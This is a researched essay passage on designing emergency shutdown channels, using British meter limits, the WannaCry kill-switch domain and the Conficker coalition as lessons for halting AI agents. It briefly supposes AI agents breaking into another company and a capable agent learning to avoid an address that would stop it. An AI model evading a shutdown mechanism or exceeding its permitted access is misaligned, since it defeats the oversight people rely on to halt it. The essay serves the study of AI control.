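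From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected products to secure them and fix known flaws. It does not require a second organisation to approve a bulk shutdown. A European manufacturer that complied fully could still switch off every inverter it had sold, and so could anyone who took over its servers.

A better rule, suggested by the British meter system, would let a manufacturer prepare a command but require a grid operator to check its effect and sign it before any inverter obeyed. The operator could immediately approve a repair to 500 faulty inverters but hold back an order to stop 500,000. Each inverter should still be able to disconnect itself immediately when it detects a local fault, because this needs no message and affects only one building.

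Since 2022, Britain has required new home car chargers to wait a random time, normally up to ten minutes, before they start or stop at a scheduled hour, so that they don't all switch at once. If inverters did the same, a 3-gigawatt shutdown would take about 5 megawatts off the grid each second, which would give operators some time to start other generators.

### What a limit costs when the stop is genuine

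Delays and limits also slow the response to real emergencies. The supplier with a 2,000-a-day limit would need 50 days to disconnect 100,000 homes. It could ask the DCC to raise the limit, which takes up to 72 hours, or up to 24 hours on the fast track if the supplier can justify the urgency. Releasing quarantined commands also takes up to 24 hours. Reconnection is a critical command too, so a supplier that had cut off 100,000 homes by mistake might face another day's delay before it could restore them all.

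If a supplier can disconnect at most L homes a day, an intruder who goes unnoticed for t days can cut off Lt homes, and a genuine order to disconnect N homes takes N/L days to carry out. Doubling the limit therefore halves the time a genuine order takes, but also doubles the number of homes an intruder can cut off. An emergency override of the limit helps only if the intruder cannot use it, so somebody outside the supplier should have to approve its use.

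Britain can accept a slow channel to its meters because it has a faster way to cut demand. On 9 August 2019 the grid unexpectedly lost several generators, and automatic relays cut off about 1.1 million customers within seconds to prevent a wider collapse. The relays reacted to the falling frequency of the supply, without an order from anyone. But they disconnected whole areas, and the power cut affected a hospital and an airport.

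AI has no equivalent of those relays for a misbehaving agent, so a limit on stop orders could do much more harm. If a shutdown channel could have halted only 100 agents a day, 1,100 of the 1,200 in OpenAI's July test would still have been running after the first day. Even a 24-hour wait for an override might have given the agents time to break into another company.

A sensible limit would therefore be based on how many people depend on a system instead of how many programs an order stops. An authority could halt all 1,200 test agents immediately, because no customer was using them. An order withdrawing a model from every hospital and bank in the world, which was the effect of the Commerce Department's letter, would need a second organisation's approval. That organisation would need staff on duty day and night to answer within minutes. If nobody answered, the authority could still stop the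 most dangerous uses or the accounts it suspected while it waited.

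## Two computer worms: WannaCry's stop domain and the Conficker coalition

In May 2017 a single researcher halted most of the worldwide WannaCry cyberattack by registering one web address, without knowing that this would stop anything. WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. Eight years earlier, containing a worm called Conficker had required Microsoft, rival security firms and the registries that manage web addresses in more than 100 countries to work together.

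### How one address stopped WannaCry

WannaCry began spreading on the morning of 12 May 2017. It entered computers through a flaw in Windows file sharing that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, encrypted their files and demanded a ransom. It infected 7,000 computers in the first hour, according to a statement to the House Science Committee (2017). The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) puts the total at more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

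Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher at the security company Kryptos Logic, got home at about 2:30 pm, obtained a copy of the worm and ran it on a test machine. The worm tried to contact an unregistered domain (the main part of a web address, such as example.com), so he registered it. Hutchins writes in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) that he had registered several thousand such domains in the past year. Registering one lets a researcher direct infected machines to their own server and see where those machines are. The practice is so common that somebody was bound to register this domain, according to Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017).

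Each time WannaCry started on a computer, it tried to connect to that domain. The worm carried on if the connection failed and quit if it succeeded. Registering the domain made the connection succeed.

Nobody realised this for hours. Kryptos Logic's chief executive put the discovery of the domain at about 3 pm British time (Neino (2017), in *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino*). Around 6:30 pm a colleague told Hutchins that registering the domain had encrypted everyone's files, while a researcher at another company tweeted that it had stopped the worm. Hutchins ran the worm twice, and it encrypted his test machine only when the domain was blocked. This delay probably explains why the National Audit Office dates the stop to the evening.

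The stop did not restore any encrypted files. A copy that had already passed the check could keep searching for machines to infect for up to 24 hours, although any new copy it made would quit if it could reach the domain.

Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) estimates that the domain prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections in two weeks. Because the worm could reinfect the same machine many times, this figure doesn't show how many computers were saved. The company has also given inconsistent figures for the harm done before the domain stopped the worm. In May it put the number of disrupted computers at a few hundred thousand, but in June Neino said the worm might have affected one to two million.

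The effect on English hospitals is better documented. WannaCry locked 34 of the 236 NHS trusts out of devices, and the NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Of the 34 trusts, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east, which NHS England believes the worm reached before the stop domain took effect. Computers at another 21 trusts contacted the domain but did not lock anyone out. Some had probably caught the worm after the domain took effect, though others may have contacted it during security checks.

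A further 46 trusts reported disruption without infection. Some had shut down email and other systems as a precaution because central advice had not arrived in time. NHS England declared a major incident at 4 pm but did not take charge of the response until 6:45 pm. By then many trusts could not receive its emails. A trusted central authority might have prevented some of the precautionary shutdowns, but only if it had acted much faster and had another way to reach the hospitals.

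### Attacks on the domain

WannaCry ran unless it received an answer from its stop domain, so an attacker could revive it by making Kryptos Logic's servers unreachable. Under the proposed AI chip licences, a chip that could not reach the licence issuer would eventually stop instead.

Before anybody attacked the servers, they were also receiving traffic from a very large botnet, a network of hijacked computers, that the company had begun monitoring the week before, and on the Friday they came close to their maximum load. Then Mirai, a botnet of hijacked internet-connected devices, flooded them with junk traffic, and another flood followed on Saturday 13 May. A month later Neino told Congress that the attacks had not stopped. According to an article carried by MacSurfer, Hutchins blamed people using copies of Mirai's published code and was fairly sure that WannaCry's authors were not involved.

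Hutchins and a colleague who goes by 2sec4u kept the domain online, and the hosting company OVH coped with the extra traffic. Amazon and Cloudflare later provided free capacity. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped make sure nobody mistook the servers for the criminals' own. By then, several organisations were protecting the one domain the worm depended on.

The defence held, giving people time to install Microsoft's fix. By the evening of Sunday 14 May, 44% of English GP practices had installed it. But a stop that works unnoticed also removes the pressure to make repairs. On 8 and 9 June the domain blocked about 275,000 infection attempts at one hospital on the American east coast, and Neino thought the hospital probably still didn't know. Kryptos Logic had seen thousands of businesses that had taken no precautions. If the domain had failed that month, they would all have lost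 their protection at once.

### Networks that lost the protection

Security staff normally block any address that malicious software contacts. With WannaCry, blocking the domain made the worm's check fail and let the worm continue. Kryptos Logic says some internet providers and firewall operators may have done this. In a comment on a summary by Ullrich, of the SANS Technology Institute, a reader warns that antivirus software could have the same effect.

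Others deliberately allowed traffic to the stop domain. The British internet provider Beaming did so on guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre and the National Crime Agency, according to Beaming's *WannaCry ransomware attack*. ThreatSTOP, which sells filters for web addresses, allowed the requests and logged them so its customers could find their infected machines.

Some networks lost the protection without blocking anything. Many companies' computers reach the web only through an intermediary server called a proxy. WannaCry could not use a proxy, so its check for the stop domain failed on those networks, as NVISO (2017) warned. When Stevens (2017) modified a copy of the worm to use a proxy, the modified copy reached the domain and did not infect the machine.

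The comment on Ullrich's summary also points to a remedy. A network could direct requests for the domain to its own server, as long as that server sent a real reply. Each network that did this had its own kill switch, which would keep working even if attackers knocked Kryptos Logic offline.

### New versions of the worm

Over the first weekend, a version appeared that checked a different domain. Matt Suiche, a researcher in Dubai, registered that domain, and attackers flooded it with traffic too. On 15 May the security company Check Point registered another domain and saw one connection a second (Check Point's *WannaCry* (2017)). Kryptos Logic says these versions hardly spread, and suspects that somebody with basic skills had edited the original.

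Removing the check altogether would have been just as easy, as Hutchins warned on 13 May. Versions without it were circulating by 17 May, according to DomainTools' *WannaCry* (2017). The domain could not have stopped these versions. They could have been disastrous, but luckily the part that encrypted files was broken.

The original check was probably a mistake as well. Hutchins thinks its purpose was to detect researchers' test systems, some of which answer requests for any domain, even one that does not exist. An answer would therefore be a sign that the worm was being studied. Another malicious program, Necurs, does this by trying five random domains, so registering one would not stop it. WannaCry's creators used a single fixed domain and never intended it as a public off-switch. The worm is therefore useful evidence of how people attack, block and come to rely on a single stop, but it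 gives no reason to expect that the next dangerous program will have one.

### Why Conficker needed a coalition

Conficker, which researchers first detected in November 2008, infected a computer and then waited for instructions. Every day it generated a list of domains and checked them for new code. Its unknown author needed to control only one of these domains, so defenders had to keep the author from controlling any of them. Defenders could not use a domain to shut the worm down themselves, because encryption prevented it from accepting commands from anyone but its author.

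| Version | First identified | Domains generated each day | Endings used, such as .com |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | 250 | 5 |
| B | 29 December 2008 | 250 | 8 |
| C | Late February 2009 | 50,000, from 1 April | More than 100 |

A smaller effort against another botnet, Srizbi, had just failed. With some help, the security firm FireEye registered the domains that Srizbi's computers would contact, but it could afford to continue for only about two weeks. The criminals then regained control.

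The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a "lessons learned" report for the Department of Homeland Security, describes how the coalition against Conficker avoided that problem. In late January 2009 Microsoft asked Neustar, the company that managed .biz, to block the worm's domains. Neustar asked ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, to waive its registration fees. ICANN agreed, although it had never received such a request. Only three companies managed the five domain endings that version A of the worm used, which kept the first agreement simple. When the coalition announced itself on 12 February, it had already registered every Conficker domain for the next ten days.

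The worm's author seems to have been following the coalition's work. Four days after the announcement, researchers identified a version that could update without contacting any of the listed domains. Version C, which generated 50,000 domains a day, followed within weeks.

Each registry could block only domains with its own ending, so a complete block needed every registry. Suppose the coalition blocked each domain with 99.99% reliability. With 250 domains a day, it would block all of them on 97.5% of days. With 50,000 a day, it would miss about five on an average day and block them all on less than 1% of days.

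The longer list made things harder for the author too. A computer with version C tried only 500 of the 50,000 domains each day, so an author who controlled one of them would reach about 1% of those computers that day. Versions A and B tried the whole list, so the author could use one missed domain to reach nearly every infected computer that was online.

That is roughly what happened in March, when the coalition failed to register two domains (three by another count in the same report) and some computers updated from version B to version C. Nearly a million computers made the change that spring.

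ICANN and the coalition then had less than three weeks to contact registries in more than 100 countries. On 1 April they blocked every domain on the list. But version C also let infected computers pass code directly to one another without using domains, and a week later the author used this route to install spam software and fake antivirus programs.

Nearly all the members The Rendon Group interviewed thought they had kept the author from using most of the botnet. They had much less success cleaning infected computers. A year after the worm appeared, versions A and B were still on between five and thirteen million machines, and some members called the cleanup an "absolute failure".

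### Members nobody could compel

One member described the group as a "coalition of the willing" whose volunteers would quit if anyone tried to force them. Its leaders therefore settled disputes and sought consensus instead of giving orders. This kept competing companies working together but made it hard to hold anyone responsible for checking the lists of domains. The errors in March were mostly human mistakes, and many members had other full-time jobs. Several thought a few paid staff would have helped, but others doubted this would have prevented every error.

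By late March the main mailing list had at least 300 people on it, and some members worried that the worm's author was one of them. The group had already moved its work into smaller teams, including one for major decisions. That restored some trust, but the teams did not always tell one another what they were doing.

The country registries were even harder to direct because most had no formal relationship with ICANN, according to SecurityWeek. Some wanted a court order before they would block a domain that somebody already owned, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. The vast majority still cooperated, but nearly all had promised to continue only until the end of 2009, and some later said they would stop blocking version C's domains.

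The worm's lists sometimes included a real company's domain, so the coalition occasionally took a legitimate website offline. Its members say this happened rarely and that they restored the sites quickly. No regulator supervised these decisions, so a small business that lost its website had to persuade the coalition to restore it.

### Dealings with governments

China quickly agreed to block its domains once a public holiday was over. Some analysts said it also took over domains that already had owners, without first checking who the owners were. A central authority could evidently act faster than a committee of volunteers, but with less care for bystanders. China kept its own data on infected machines, and attempts to share data with the United States caused conflict within the group.

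The American government paid for some of the research that decoded the worm, but otherwise contributed little. One member described the government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". Staff from its computer emergency team joined the mailing list only in mid-March, and most members who discussed the matter said that the group gave the government information but rarely got any back. In May 2009 President Obama criticised the "disorganized response to Conficker", which members took to mean the government's own response.

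Some coalition members thought the US government should have led the effort, while others feared that American leadership would politicise cooperation with other countries. An American order would not have bound the Chinese registry in any case. Members agreed that finding the worm's author was a job for the police, who had not publicly identified anyone when The Rendon Group wrote its report.

The report relies on interviews with 15 coalition members, who also reviewed a draft, so it may be biased in the coalition's favor. Nobody knows what the worm's author planned, so we can't know how much harm the group prevented. Some researchers thought the publicity had scared the worm's author off, and a few suspected that Conficker had always been a decoy.

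Both worms were easier to predict than an AI system would be. Researchers could calculate Conficker's domains months ahead by reading its code, but nobody can work out an AI agent's next move from its model weights. WannaCry kept making the same check after it became public knowledge, whereas a capable agent might learn that an address would stop it and avoid that address. The people who responded to Conficker are a closer parallel, since the firms behind an AI agent, as Perez argues, also control only parts of it.
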